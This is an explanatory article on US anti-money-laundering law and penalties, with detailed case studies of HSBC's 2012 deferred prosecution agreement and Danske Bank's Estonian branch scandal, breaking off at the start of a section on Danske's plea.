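# Landmark anti-money-laundering enforcement cases and what their penalties achieved

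## How money-laundering rules are enforced and which penalties exist

Money laundering means moving the proceeds of crime to hide where they came from. A drug dealer who bought a house with a suitcase of cash would attract questions, so the dealer first puts the cash into a bank or an exchange and moves it through accounts that hide its owner, until it looks like ordinary income. In one common pattern, the funnel account, people deposit cash in one place and others soon withdraw it far away, sometimes in another country. Under the U.S. Code, sending money across the US border is laundering if the sender knows that the money comes from crime and that the transfer serves to hide its source, location or ownership, or to avoid a reporting rule.

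Banks can see money-laundering payments as they happen, but police rarely do, so US law requires private firms to monitor for them. The main statute is the Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) of 1970, administered by the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau. Firms send reports to FinCEN, and investigators search them for leads. In September 2026, FinCEN used 33,904 of these reports to identify about $12.7 billion in suspicious activity tied to overseas investment scams, according to *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Morrison Foerster.

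Monitoring customers costs a firm money and drives some of them away, so penalties have to outweigh the temptation to neglect it. Changpeng Zhao, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, knew that identity checks would lead some customers to go elsewhere, according to the IRS's *Binance and CEO plead guilty to federal charges in $4 billion resolution* (2023).

### What a bank must do

FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024), which imposed a $1.3 billion fine on TD Bank, lists a bank's duties. The bank must first have an anti-money-laundering (AML) programme with five parts: internal policies and controls, independent testing, a named officer who runs the programme day to day, staff training, and checks on customers in proportion to the risk they pose. The board must give the officer authority, independence and resources as well as the title.

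The customer checks are called know-your-customer (KYC) checks. A bank has to establish who the customer is, understand what the account is for, and build a risk profile for judging later activity. One group of TD Bank customers predicted annual sales of no more than $1 million and then moved over $1 billion through the bank. The bank could compare the activity with that estimate, but it still failed to report it until law enforcement asked about the group.

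Monitoring comes next. Software compares transactions with known patterns of crime and raises alerts, and investigators decide whether each alert has an innocent explanation. If it does not, the bank files a suspicious activity report (SAR). The duty covers transactions of $5,000 or more, alone or added together, where the bank knows, suspects or has reason to suspect any of the following:

- the money comes from crime, or the transaction disguises money that does;
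- the customer is trying to evade the BSA's reporting or record-keeping rules;
- the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose or does not fit the customer, and the bank can find no reasonable explanation.

A bank generally has 30 days from first detecting suspicious activity to file a suspicious activity report (SAR). It may not reveal that a SAR exists, but according to Morrison Foerster, five federal agencies confirmed in September 2026 that banks may still discuss the underlying transactions with the customer.

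A bank must file a currency transaction report within 15 days whenever a customer deposits, withdraws or exchanges more than $10,000 in cash, even if nothing seems suspicious. Smaller amounts that together exceed $10,000 count too. The bank must also verify and record the name and address of whoever presents the money.

Some of these duties may change. On 17 November, FinCEN proposed revising the customer checks, a move the federal deposit insurer welcomed (FDIC, 2026). Public comments are due 60 days after the proposal is published.

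### Who can act against the same bank

A US bank with a weak anti-money-laundering programme can face action from half a dozen authorities. Only the Justice Department can bring federal criminal charges. FinCEN has overall authority for civil enforcement of the BSA but leaves routine examinations to banking supervisors. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) charters and supervises national banks, and can also penalise them under separate banking law. The Federal Reserve supervises the companies that own banks.

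The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) enforces sanctions law, which is separate from money-laundering law, but a bank with poor controls can easily break both. HSBC broke both, and its 2012 settlement covered drug money as well as payments for customers in Cuba, Iran, Libya, Sudan and Burma. State regulators can also bring their own cases. In July 2026 New York's Department of Financial Services fined the Swedish bank Swedbank $50 million for withholding information from its investigation. Morrison Foerster notes that the penalty did not address the underlying AML conduct. For exchanges and brokers, market regulators do the job that supervisors do for banks. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which oversees derivatives, joined the Binance settlement.

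Supervisors may soon be able to act in fewer cases. FinCEN (2026) proposed in April that, once a bank has properly established an anti-money-laundering programme, regulators could bring certain actions only over the most serious deficiencies in how the bank runs it. The Federal Reserve made a matching proposal in July.

### Civil violations, crimes and laundering

"Wilful" has different meanings in civil and criminal cases. In a civil case, FinCEN need only show reckless disregard or wilful blindness, not that the bank knew it was breaking the law or had a bad motive. In a criminal case, prosecutors must prove wilfulness beyond reasonable doubt, which generally means proving that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful. TD Bank admitted wilfulness only in the civil sense in FinCEN's order, although it pleaded guilty to crimes on the same day.

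The U.S. Code's *Civil penalties* provision makes partners, directors, officers and employees liable as well as firms. In 2024 FinCEN could charge up to $69,733 for each day without an adequate programme. For each missing or defective report, it could charge that sum or the size of the transaction, whichever was greater, up to $278,937. Charging the daily maximum once for each day of the roughly twelve years that FinCEN examined at TD Bank gives a little over $300 million, less than a quarter of the penalty it imposed. Thousands of SAR violations made the maximum penalty far higher.

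Under the U.S. Code's *Criminal penalties* provision, a wilful breach of the Bank Secrecy Act carries a fine of up to $250,000, up to five years in prison, or both. Money laundering carries heavier penalties. According to the Justice Department, these are up to twenty years in prison and a fine of $500,000 or twice the value of the property, whichever is greater.

Prosecutors can charge a bank with failing to run an anti-money-laundering programme if its controls were missing, without connecting it to any particular criminal's money. Laundering is a separate offence that requires knowledge that the money is dirty. According to the Justice Department's *HSBC Holdings Plc. and HSBC Bank USA N.A. Admit to Anti-Money Laundering*, at least $881 million in drug proceeds passed through HSBC's US bank, yet prosecutors charged HSBC with control failures and sanctions offences rather than laundering.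 In 2024, TD Bank pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money. The IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024) quotes the attorney general calling it the first US bank to do so. Five of its employees had conspired with one of the laundering networks that used the bank.

The choice of charge can decide whether a bank survives. Under the U.S. Code's *Violation of provisions of chapter*, the OCC must begin proceedings to terminate a national bank's charter after a conviction for laundering, and may do so after a conviction for a wilful BSA offence. Before closing the bank, it must weigh what senior officers knew, how far the bank cooperated, what controls it has added, and whether the local community would lose needed banking services.

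TD Bank's pleas appear to have avoided both triggers. Latham & Watkins' *Landmark Bank Secrecy Act Resolution Signals Increasing Focus* (2024) describes a single count against the bank itself, under the general federal conspiracy statute, which the charter provision does not mention. The bank's parent, a holding company with no bank charter, pleaded guilty to the BSA offences.

### The sanctions and who can lift them

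A fine punishes a crime, while a regulator can impose a civil money penalty without a conviction and can agree to waive part of it. Forfeiture permanently takes money or property connected with the offence from the firm, and the attorney general decides whether any of it goes to victims (Galeotti, 2025, *Guidance on Coordinating Corporate Resolution Penalties in Parallel Criminal, Civil, Regulatory*).

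Under a consent order, a firm accepts a regulator's binding instructions without a trial. The firm must pay to fix its compliance failures, and the regulator decides when it has done enough. This work often includes a lookback, in which outside consultants search old transactions for suspicious activity that the firm missed. TD Bank's lookback starts with transactions from 2018, and the final report is due by April 2027.

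Prosecutors can settle a case without convicting the firm. In a deferred prosecution agreement (DPA), they file a charge but drop it later if the firm meets set conditions. The firm pays and accepts years of obligations, and prosecutors can revive the case if it breaks the terms. HSBC's DPA ran for five years. In a non-prosecution agreement, prosecutors don't file the charge at all. Victims may miss out on restitution under either agreement, because a court can order it only after a conviction.

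A guilty plea gives the firm a criminal record, which only a court or a presidential pardon can remove. Danske Bank pleaded guilty in 2022, Binance in 2023 and TD Bank in 2024. A court can add probation, a period of supervision during which a further breach brings the firm back before the judge. TD Bank received five years of probation, according to ABA Banking Journal (2024).

A monitor is an outside person or firm that tests compliance and reports to the authorities. The monitored company pays the monitor and gives it access to company files, and the authority that required the monitor can end the appointment early. For TD Bank, FinCEN chose a monitor from three candidates the bank proposed, set a four-year term and kept the right to extend it by a year. The bank may not hire its monitor for two years after the monitorship ends. The Justice Department separately required a three-year monitorship.

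Other sanctions restrict what a firm or a person can do:

- An asset cap limits a bank's total assets. It costs the bank future growth, and the regulator lifts it once the bank has fixed its failures. TD Bank's US business has been under one since 2024.
- An industry ban bars a person from working in banking. It costs the firm a manager and the manager a career, and a return needs the consent of the agency that issued the ban.
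- Loss of access to dollars can destroy a foreign bank, because it needs accounts at US banks to make dollar payments. The Treasury can cut those accounts off with a measure under section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act, and only the Treasury can withdraw it.

### Why the headline totals do not add up

When several agencies penalise the same conduct, each usually counts some of the money paid to the others towards its own penalty, which lawyers call crediting. Since 2018 the Justice Department has instructed prosecutors to avoid needless duplication of penalties, in a section of their manual titled *Coordination of Parallel Criminal, Civil, Regulatory, and Administrative Proceedings*.

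Four agencies imposed penalties on TD Bank totalling about $3.76 billion, but the bank paid about $3.09 billion because some payments counted towards more than one penalty. The Justice Department imposed $1.887 billion, FinCEN $1.3 billion, the OCC $450 million and the Federal Reserve $123.5 million. The Justice Department counted $123.5 million of its forfeiture towards the Federal Reserve's penalty. FinCEN counted $543 million of the bank's payments to the Justice Department and the OCC towards its own penalty, so it collected $757 million.

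*FinCEN Sets the Bar Higher, Again* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Willkie, puts FinCEN's penalty against Binance at $3.4 billion. Adding that to the Justice Department's $4.316 billion would count some of the same money twice, because the department credited about $1.8 billion towards its partner agencies' settlements.

The amounts in the table are net of credits, except that Binance's is the Justice Department's total before it passed on the credited share.

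| Case | Amount | Form of resolution | Added conditions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSBC, 2012 | $1.92 billion | Five-year DPA and civil penalties | Outside monitoring, deferred executive bonuses | Justice Department |
| Binance, 2023 | $4.32 billion | Guilty pleas by the company and its chief executive | Three-year monitor; chief executive resigned | IRS |
| TD Bank, 2024 | $3.09 billion | Guilty pleas by the bank and its US parent; civil orders | Probation, two monitorships, asset cap, lookback | ABA Banking Journal, FinCEN |
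| UBS Financial Services, 2026 | $125 million | Civil consent order | Lookback, independent programme review | FinCEN |

Crediting continued in the much smaller UBS case, against the Swiss bank's US brokerage. In *UBS Faces $125 Million FinCEN Penalty in Four-Regulator AML Case*, Chepkova (2026) counted $173 million in nominal penalties, of which FinCEN credited $48 million against its own. FinCEN will also waive up to $15 million if the firm completes the review and carries out its recommendations. This was the second offence for UBS Financial Services, which had paid FinCEN $14.5 million in 2018 and promised to repair the monitoring system that later failed again.

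Criminal fines may become harder to offset with payments to other agencies. In June 2025 Galeotti, head of the Justice Department's Criminal Division, told its prosecutors that they should generally not reduce a criminal fine because a company is paying another US agency, unless that agency also uses the money to support victims. Criminal fines go into a fund for crime victims, whereas many civil penalties go to the Treasury's general account. The instruction does not bind FinCEN, which can still subtract what a bank pays to prosecutors from its own penalty, so the effect on the bank's total bill depends on which agency gives the credit.

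## HSBC, 2012: a record payment without a conviction

On 11 December 2012 HSBC, a London-based bank with offices in more than 80 countries, agreed to pay US authorities $1.92 billion for letting drug money through its accounts and for breaking sanctions. No company had paid more in a Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) prosecution. Prosecutors filed four felony charges against the bank but promised to drop them after five years if it complied with the agreement. They charged none of its staff.

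As part of the deal, HSBC accepted the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2012) as true. It describes how HSBC's American subsidiary failed to monitor money from Mexico and how HSBC companies outside the United States hid payments for sanctioned countries from that subsidiary.

### How the drug money got through

The subsidiary, HSBC Bank USA, held correspondent accounts, which let a foreign bank's customers send and receive dollars through an American bank. The American bank does not know those customers, so it has to check the foreign bank instead. From at least 2006 to 2010, HSBC Bank USA did not check other HSBC companies, including HSBC Mexico. Its anti-money-laundering (AML) manuals exempted them, although the law makes no exception for banks with the same parent.

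HSBC Bank USA's payment-monitoring software sorted customers into four risk levels (standard, medium, cautionary and high), mainly by country. The bank knowingly set the software to skip wire transfers from customers in standard and medium countries unless it had separately rated the customer as high risk. Between 2006 and 2009, that left more than $200 trillion in transfers unreviewed, about two-thirds of the total. Mexico had the lowest rating until May 2009, even though the State Department had classed it as a primary money-laundering concern since 2000. As a result, the software skipped 316,000 transactions from HSBC Mexico, worth more than $670 billion.

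HSBC Bank USA also bought and sold physical cash in bulk and controlled about 60% of the world market. It had no software to monitor this business. One compliance officer, or at times two, reviewed the transactions of 500 to 600 customers by hand. In April 2006 FinCEN warned banks that traffickers were smuggling drug cash into Mexico and sending it back through Mexican institutions. Three months later HSBC Bank USA stopped its monthly monitoring of cash from other HSBC companies. By the end of 2008 it had bought another $9.4 billion in banknotes from HSBC Mexico.

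Cost-cutting made this worse. In 2007 senior executives told the AML department to freeze staffing, as part of a drive to raise the bank's return on equity. When the AML director left that year, the head of compliance took on the job as well as her own. An internal review in March 2008 found four employees handling 13,000 to 15,000 alerts about suspicious wires each month, or more than 3,000 each. By 2012 about 430 people were doing the same work.

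HSBC's leaders in London knew far more about the problems at its Mexican bank than the American subsidiary did. When HSBC bought the bank in 2002, the group's head of compliance saw no recognisable compliance function there. In February 2008 Mexican officials told HSBC Mexico's chief executive that police had a recording of a drug lord recommending the bank for laundering. The warning went straight to the group's chief executive, yet HSBC Mexico exported over $4.1 billion in cash that year, more than ever before. At the end of the year, it still had 675 accounts open that it had already decided to close on suspicion of laundering. Nobody in London warned the American subsidiary, which learned of the trouble from the US investigation in 2010. When the subsidiary's general counsel asked why, the group's head of compliance replied that HSBC does not "air the dirty linen of one affiliate with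 another".

Much of the money moved through a system called the Black Market Peso Exchange. Traffickers smuggled cash from American drug sales into Mexico and deposited it at HSBC branches. Lanny Breuer, who then headed the Justice Department's Criminal Division, described boxes of cash that fitted the exact dimensions of the teller windows (*Assistant Attorney General Lanny A. Breuer Speaks at the HSBC Press Conference*). Brokers bought the dollars from the cartels at a discount, paying with pesos that belonged to Colombian businessmen. The brokers then wired the dollars to exporters in the United States, who shipped ordinary goods to those businessmen. The cartels ended up with pesos in Colombia, and the wire transfers looked like payments for trade.

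Investigators traced at least $881 million in drug proceeds through HSBC Bank USA. That is a tiny share of the $670 billion in transfers from Mexico that the bank did not monitor. Most of those transfers may have been lawful, but because the bank did not check them, nobody can say how much drug money it handled.

### Payments with the names removed

The sanctions offences were more deliberate. American banks use software filters to stop payments that involve sanctioned countries, companies or people. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, HSBC companies got about $660 million in prohibited payments past those filters from 2000 to 2006. About $250 million involved Burma, $183 million Iran, $169 million Sudan, $30 million Cuba and $28 million Libya.

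HSBC's European arm used two main methods to keep names out of payments sent through the United States. Banks in sanctioned countries added notes such as "do not mention our name in NY" to their payment instructions, and HSBC employees deleted the names by hand. HSBC also split payments into two messages. One went directly to the recipient's bank and named everyone involved, while the other moved the money through the United States without naming the customer.

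In 2003 the group's head of compliance acknowledged that altering the messages could lead to action against HSBC for breaching sanctions. Compliance staff told the European arm to stop. The European arm appealed, citing business opportunities among other reasons, and won extensions until 2006. During these years the American subsidiary repeatedly protested that it could not screen payments without the names.

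Some of the hidden business was legal. Until 2008, American banks could relay certain dollar payments connected with Iran if the payments passed between two non-Iranian foreign banks. HSBC handled about $20 billion in payments that would otherwise have qualified, but its staff concealed these too, so the American banks could not check whether they were lawful.

### What HSBC agreed to

HSBC forfeited $1.256 billion, which combined the $881 million in laundered money and $375 million in sanctions violations listed in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement*. The bank therefore gave up as much as the illegal money prosecutors had counted, rather than just its fees for moving it. It acknowledged that the $881 million had passed through transactions that broke the laundering laws, although prosecutors did not charge the bank itself with laundering.

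HSBC also paid $665 million in civil penalties: $500 million to the OCC, its main American supervisor, and $165 million to the Federal Reserve. FinCEN imposed a $500 million penalty and the Treasury's sanctions office imposed one of $375 million, but the Justice Department said HSBC's other payments satisfied both.

The total was about 11% of HSBC's profit for the previous year, which CNNMoney's *HSBC* (2012) put at $16.8 billion. HSBC's shares rose 0.6% on the day. An analyst quoted by the Associated Press (2012) expected the deal to bring higher compliance costs and perhaps some lost American business, but nothing material.

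The deferred prosecution agreement (DPA) imposed conditions on HSBC for five years, and the Justice Department could extend them by up to a year or end them early. The department alone would decide whether HSBC had broken the terms. If it decided that HSBC had, prosecutors could revive the charges and use the bank's admissions as evidence. HSBC also had to accept an independent monitor for the five years. Prosecutors in Manhattan made a separate two-year agreement with HSBC, according to Global Legal Post.

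Before the agreement, HSBC had clawed back deferred bonuses from senior staff in its North American business, including the chief executive, the chief compliance officer and the AML director. It then agreed to defer part of the bonuses of the group's most senior managers until the agreement ended. A senior executive with a bad compliance record could also lose the whole year's bonus. Under the prosecutors' first draft, a failing compliance score would have cancelled the bonus automatically. *Too Big to Jail* (2016), a report by Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee, traces the change to negotiations in the last weeks before the deal.

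### Why prosecutors deferred the charges

In the agreement, the U.S. Department of Justice said it was entering into the deal because HSBC had accepted responsibility, made extensive reforms, promised more, settled the government's claims and cooperated with the investigation. The bank had investigated itself, made employees available for interviews and handed over evidence. Loretta Lynch, the federal prosecutor in Brooklyn, also stressed to reporters how quickly and extensively the bank had cooperated.

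Breuer also mentioned the bank's size, which is not on the list. In remarks broadcast by Connecticut Public (2012), he called the collateral consequences of a harsher outcome "certainly a factor". He told reporters that prosecutors did not want to bring HSBC down or put thousands of innocent people out of work. They had in mind the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after its conviction in the Enron scandal, with the loss of 25,000 jobs. The Supreme Court later overturned the conviction.

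James Cox, a law professor at Duke University, told New Hampshire Public Radio (2012) that a conviction might force HSBC to close in a similar way, because the bank could lose its licence and some pension plans could have to withdraw their money.

HSBC would not necessarily, by law, have lost its charter if convicted. Prosecutors were considering a plea to BSA offences only, which would have left the OCC free to decide whether to begin proceedings against the charter. If it had begun them, HSBC could have pointed to its cooperation and new controls at a hearing, and could have challenged the result in court under the U.S. Code.

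Prosecutors also had a way to convict HSBC without triggering that law. The charter provision does not cover sanctions offences, and it applies to the American bank rather than its London parent, so a guilty plea by the parent to the sanctions charges would have left the charter intact, as TD Bank's pleas appear to have done in 2024. Such a plea might still have frightened HSBC's lenders and investors, so it would have addressed only part of Cox's concern.

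### What officials said in private

The Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee argued in 2016 that officials had decided the case out of fear for the financial system. Their report, which the committee never adopted, relies on Treasury emails because the Justice Department gave the committee no records of its own deliberations.

The emails show that on 4 September 2012 the head of the Justice Department's money-laundering section told other agencies that it was considering a guilty plea. An email three days later referred to the section's internal recommendation to seek one. On 10 September George Osborne, the British finance minister, wrote to the chairman of the Federal Reserve, with a copy to the US Treasury secretary. He warned that prosecuting a bank as important as HSBC could spread financial trouble, particularly in Europe and Asia.

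The agencies spoke again the next day. The OCC could not rule out a hearing on HSBC's charter. Officials from Britain's Financial Services Authority, then HSBC's home regulator, warned that even the threat of losing the charter could cause a global financial disaster. The Justice Department was still strongly considering a prosecution but wanted to understand the consequences first. On 7 November Attorney General Eric Holder joined a meeting with HSBC executives where the department offered the bank a DPA.

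The House Financial Services Committee's Republican staff concluded that Holder and other leaders had overruled their own specialists because they feared the consequences of prosecuting. The order of events supports this, as does Holder's Senate testimony in March 2013 that the size of some institutions made them difficult to prosecute. Two months later, he told the House that banks were "not too big to jail" and that the department would bring any case it could prove. But the emails were written by Treasury officials reporting what they had heard from another department. They show that prosecutors took the warnings seriously, but not how much weight Holder gave those warnings against HSBC's cooperation and reforms.

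The emails are also weak evidence that a conviction would have caused a crisis. The most severe warnings came from British officials, who were defending one of their country's largest banks. When the Justice Department asked the US Treasury for guidance, the Treasury said it could not offer a meaningful assessment. Prosecutors therefore had to decide whether to seek a conviction for a known offence when nobody had measured how likely it was to cause a crisis.

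### The case against the deal

Jimmy Gurulé, a law professor at Notre Dame and former assistant attorney general, said the settlement made a mockery of the criminal justice system. His main complaint was that nobody at HSBC faced charges. He told the Associated Press that the lesson for bankers was that they could launder money for cartels without fear of prosecution as long as they did it as part of their job. The fine did not address this complaint because HSBC's shareholders paid it.

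Breuer replied that the Mexican failures were negligence: HSBC's staff had lacked the necessary controls but had not set out to launder money. He also suggested, CNNMoney reported, that the London staff who had hidden the sanctions payments might be beyond the reach of American law. The negligence explanation helps to explain why prosecutors did not charge laundering, which requires knowledge that the money is dirty. It fits less well with the charges they did file, because HSBC admitted wilfully failing to run an adequate AML programme.

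A guilty plea by the bank would not have answered Gurulé's objection either, because it would have convicted the company but no individuals. The DPA left prosecutors free to charge HSBC's staff, even for conduct the bank had disclosed, but they had charged no one by the time of the House staff report.

Other critics opposed any use of DPAs for large companies. Russell Mokhiber, editor of the newsletter *Corporate Crime Reporter*, argued in comments published by the Institute for Public Accuracy that prosecutors had devised such agreements for minor street crimes, and that twenty years earlier a major company that broke the law would have had to plead guilty. The law firm Paul, Weiss counted two DPAs in 2000 and 63 between the start of 2010 and mid-2013. Critics argue that without the threat of a conviction, penalties become a cost of doing business. According to the Cornell International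 Law Journal, prosecutors answer that DPAs give them an option between going to trial and bringing no charges.

In HSBC's case the middle course was demanding. A guilty plea could have included the same payment, monitor and repairs, so HSBC mainly avoided a conviction and its consequences. Lynch defended the agreement as demanding when senators were considering her nomination as attorney general. In a written answer quoted in emptywheel's *As Part of Confirmation Process, Loretta Lynch Suggested DOJ Didn’t Have Enough*, she cited the judge in the case, who had found some of the agreement's measures "extraordinary" and the decision to approve it easy.

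That judge, John Gleeson, had claimed the power to approve or reject the deal's terms. Prosecutors and HSBC both argued that the court had no such power. In July 2013 Gleeson wrote that the court was not "a potted plant", as American Banker reported, and then approved the agreement. Four years later an appeals court sided with the government. Cleary Gottlieb's *Second Circuit Holds that U.S. Deferred Prosecution Agreements Are Not Subject to* (2017) explains that judges may not supervise how a DPA is carried out unless there are signs of impropriety. When they approve one, they may check only that it is genuine and not a way around the law on speedy trials.

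The deferred-prosecution agreement differed clearly from a guilty plea, which a judge must accept before passing sentence. The University of Virginia School of Law's *Second Circuit Ruling on HSBC Deferred-Prosecution Agreement Suggests Judges Are Potted Plants* criticises the result of the Second Circuit's ruling. After the ruling, almost everything depended on prosecutors, who wrote the terms with the bank, judged whether it had complied and decided what to do if it had not.

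Breuer reserved the right to prosecute HSBC fully if it broke the agreement in any way, but this threat also had a weakness. HSBC remained as large and as connected after 2012 as before, so a prosecution would have carried many of the same dangers. If those dangers had stopped prosecutors from seeking a conviction for laundering failures on this scale, HSBC had reason to doubt that a lesser breach of the agreement would lead to one.

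### HSBC after the settlement

HSBC Bank USA expanded its AML department from 92 full-time employees and 25 consultants in January 2010 to about 880 employees and 267 consultants by May 2012. It spent $244 million on AML in 2011, roughly nine times as much as in 2009. It replaced its old software with a system that monitored every wire transfer. It also closed its banknote business and ended 109 correspondent relationships. The wider group sold 42 businesses and left nine countries.

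HSBC made all of these changes before the settlement. It was already under investigation, and its American supervisors had ordered it to fix its controls in October 2010. The penalty cannot have caused the changes, although the prospect of one may have sped them up. The exits are also ambiguous evidence, because leaving a country lowers a bank's own risk but does not make it better at spotting criminals where it stays.

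The agreement committed HSBC to further work. The bank had begun to review its know-your-customer files across the group and put the cost of the first phase at $700 million over five years (HSBC, 2012). It also promised to apply the strictest AML standards used anywhere in the group to all its operations.

The five-year agreement ended in December 2017. HSBC announced that it had kept all its commitments and that the Justice Department would ask the court to dismiss the charges, according to Common Dreams (2017). Its terms barred prosecutors from filing the same charges again after the dismissal. Weissman (2017), president of the consumer group Public Citizen, wrote in *A Travesty of Justice* that the "sword of Damocles" over the bank had turned out to be made of foam. The outcome shows only that prosecutors had found no breach they were willing to act on, not that HSBC's controls were sound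 by then.

HSBC was back in the same Brooklyn court just over five weeks later. It admitted misusing confidential information from two corporate clients in currency trades that earned it $46.4 million. Prosecutors charged it with two counts of wire fraud but again deferred the prosecution, this time for three years, under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2018). HSBC paid a penalty of $63.1 million and gave up another $38.4 million, which would fund any compensation to one of the clients. Prosecutors had found its early cooperation deficient, but they still took 15% off the lowest fine in the guideline range and did not require a monitor.

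Prosecutors recorded that HSBC had no criminal history when it committed the fraud that led to the second agreement, although the agreement looks like leniency towards a repeat offender. The case therefore provides little evidence about whether the 2012 penalty changed the bank's behaviour, but it does show that one DPA did not prevent another.

In 2021, the UK's financial regulator fined HSBC for failures in transaction monitoring that overlapped with the years of the deferred prosecution agreement, when the bank was supposed to be raising its standards worldwide. The agreement had expired by the time of the fine, so American prosecutors could no longer use a breach of it to revive the 2012 charges.

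## Danske Bank, 2022: a guilty plea after leaving the Baltic states

Ten years after prosecutors deferred the charges against HSBC, Danske Bank pleaded guilty in New York to conspiring to commit bank fraud and agreed to forfeit about $2 billion. Danske is Denmark's largest bank and had no branch in the United States. It had lied to American banks so that customers of its small Estonian branch, many of them Russian, could keep making dollar payments. By the time of the plea, it had closed those customers' accounts and left Estonia.

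### A small branch with very large payments

Danske acquired the Estonian business in 2007, when it bought Sampo Bank of Finland for just over €4 billion. The business already served people and companies from outside Estonia, and Danske kept them as customers. The *Report on the Non-Resident Portfolio at Danske Bank's Estonian branch* (2018), which Danske commissioned from the Danish law firm Bruun & Hjejle, counts about 10,000 such customers between 2007 and 2015. Most came from Russia, the United Kingdom and the British Virgin Islands.

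About €200 billion passed through their accounts in those nine years. The figure covers money that arrived from outside and left again, whether or not it came from crime. The investigators examined the 6,200 customers with the most warning signs and found nearly all of them suspicious. They expected a large part of the payments to be suspicious too, but did not check them one by one.

These clients made up 2% to 4% of the branch's customers, yet they brought in about half of its profit before credit losses in 2007 and 99% in 2013. The branch held about 0.5% of the group's assets, and in 2011 it earned 10.7% of the group's pre-tax profit.

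Head office could not see the payments because the branch had its own computer system and kept many of its records in Estonian or Russian. Danske had planned to move the branch onto the group's system, which would have let head office monitor transactions directly. In August 2008 its executives cancelled the move as too expensive. They noted that the bank would need to put more effort into compliance instead, but the branch kept checking payments mainly by hand.

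### What head office heard

The first warnings came within months of the purchase. In June 2007 Russia's central bank wrote to the Danish financial supervisor about doubtful transactions worth billions of roubles a month by the Estonian bank's customers. It said the transactions were possibly linked to tax evasion or money laundering. The supervisor forwarded the letter to Danske's executives. In August the Estonian supervisor, Finantsinspektsioon, reported that the bank's written rules were mostly adequate but its practice was not. Danske told the Danish supervisor that the Estonian inspectors had made no "material observations". Its compliance department received an English summary of their report more than three weeks later.

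When the Danish supervisor asked again in 2012, Danske's head of compliance repeated the branch's assurances without checking them, according to the statement of facts that Danske accepted from the U.S. Department of Justice. Internal audits were no more reliable, because the branch's own employees had carried out nearly all of them. An audit in November 2012 gave the branch's anti-money-laundering (AML) controls the top rating.

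In June 2013 a correspondent bank told Danske that it wanted to stop handling the branch's dollar payments. A disclosure order published by the Danish courts identifies the bank as JPMorgan. Danske then reviewed the business, and staff in Copenhagen remarked that unusually high profit is normally a warning sign. When an executive suggested in October that Danske might have to shrink the business, the chief executive, Thomas Borgen, called for "a middle ground".

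### Howard Wilkinson's reports

Howard Wilkinson, a senior employee at the branch, emailed his first report on 27 December 2013 to a member of Danske's executive board and to staff in compliance, audit and Baltic banking. Its title included the words "knowingly dealing with criminals in Estonia Branch". The report concerned a customer that had filed false financial accounts with the British company register. Wilkinson wrote that a branch employee had helped the customer replace them with new ones that were also false. He added that the branch had decided that September to close the customer's bank accounts, apparently after discovering that the customer's owners included the Putin family and the FSB, Russia's security service. He reported three more customers in January and raised further concerns in March and April.

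Auditors from Copenhagen confirmed some of the allegations within weeks. A branch employee told three of them that the files did not identify the real owners because the names could cause problems for customers if the Russian authorities asked for information. Borgen responded to the findings by saying that the bank should consider stopping new business at once and winding down existing business. An outside consultancy then found 17 control deficiencies, all critical or significant.

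In May 2014 two Danske executives cancelled an outside investigation into misconduct, partly because they feared more "drama". The compliance department took over, using a list of Wilkinson's allegations that left out collusion between staff and customers. By October, internal auditors were telling the executive board that the bank had investigated every allegation. The board of directors never received Wilkinson's emails, and Danske did not disclose his allegations to any authority until the Danish supervisor asked for information at the end of 2017.

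Borgen also advised the directors in June 2014 against rushing out of the Baltic states, because haste might lower the price of any sale. Customers in the portfolio moved about $40 billion more through the United States between 2014 and early 2016, when the last accounts closed. Bruun & Hjejle found that a proper wind-down began only in the second half of 2015, under pressure from correspondent banks and the Estonian supervisor. Head office already had the facts from Wilkinson, but the bank ended the business only when it was threatened with losing its dollar accounts.

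### Why prosecutors charged fraud

Unlike HSBC, Danske had no American subsidiary that prosecutors could charge under the Bank Secrecy Act (BSA), and it had withdrawn an application for a New York branch in 2013. Prosecutors based their case instead on what Danske had told its correspondent banks.

American banks ask foreign correspondent banks detailed questions about their customers and controls to help decide whether to open or keep an account. A foreign bank that knowingly gives false answers to get an account can therefore commit bank fraud, even if the American bank loses no money. In *United States v. Danske Bank*, the lawyers Dawson and Leotta (2023) call this a new theory of liability for foreign banks. They trace the approach to a 2021 case in which the office that prosecuted Danske convicted two businessmen of disguising card payments for cannabis, although the banks involved had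 earned fees from the payments.

The earliest evidence against Danske dates from September 2008, when staff in Tallinn told visitors from an American bank that they advised some customers to split their activity between several companies to avoid that bank's monitoring. Two months later, executives from Copenhagen told the American bank that it had misunderstood. They promised that Tallinn would have monitoring software by the end of 2009, but it never did.

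After that bank decided to leave in 2013, Danske looked for a "plan b". It told another American bank that it wanted to concentrate its payments with fewer providers, and did not mention the first bank's concerns. The second bank wanted confirmation that checks in Estonia met Danish standards, which a Danske manager warned colleagues they could not honestly give. The branch's head of AML nevertheless filled in the bank's forms, stating that the branch had no high-risk customers and some automatic monitoring. The account opened in October 2013 and carried about $3.8 billion for non-resident customers. In 2015 the second bank asked Danske to stop sending it payments for shell companies, which exist mainly on paper and can hide an owner, but Danske sent more of them.

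The second bank looks more clearly deceived than the first. The first bank's staff heard in 2008 that the branch had no automatic monitoring and that some customers were shell companies whose owners wanted to stay hidden, yet the bank kept the account for five more years. Its employees said they would have recommended closing the account immediately if they had known that Danske's later assurances were false.

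Dawson and Leotta argue that the theory covers virtually every sizeable foreign bank, because nearly all of them need to make dollar payments and must answer such questions. But the theory applies only if the bank lies. A foreign bank that admitted to weak controls would not commit this kind of fraud, though it would probably lose its account. The case gave prosecutors a way to punish a foreign bank for deceiving American banks, but it did not extend the BSA to the foreign bank's own controls.

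### The plea and probation

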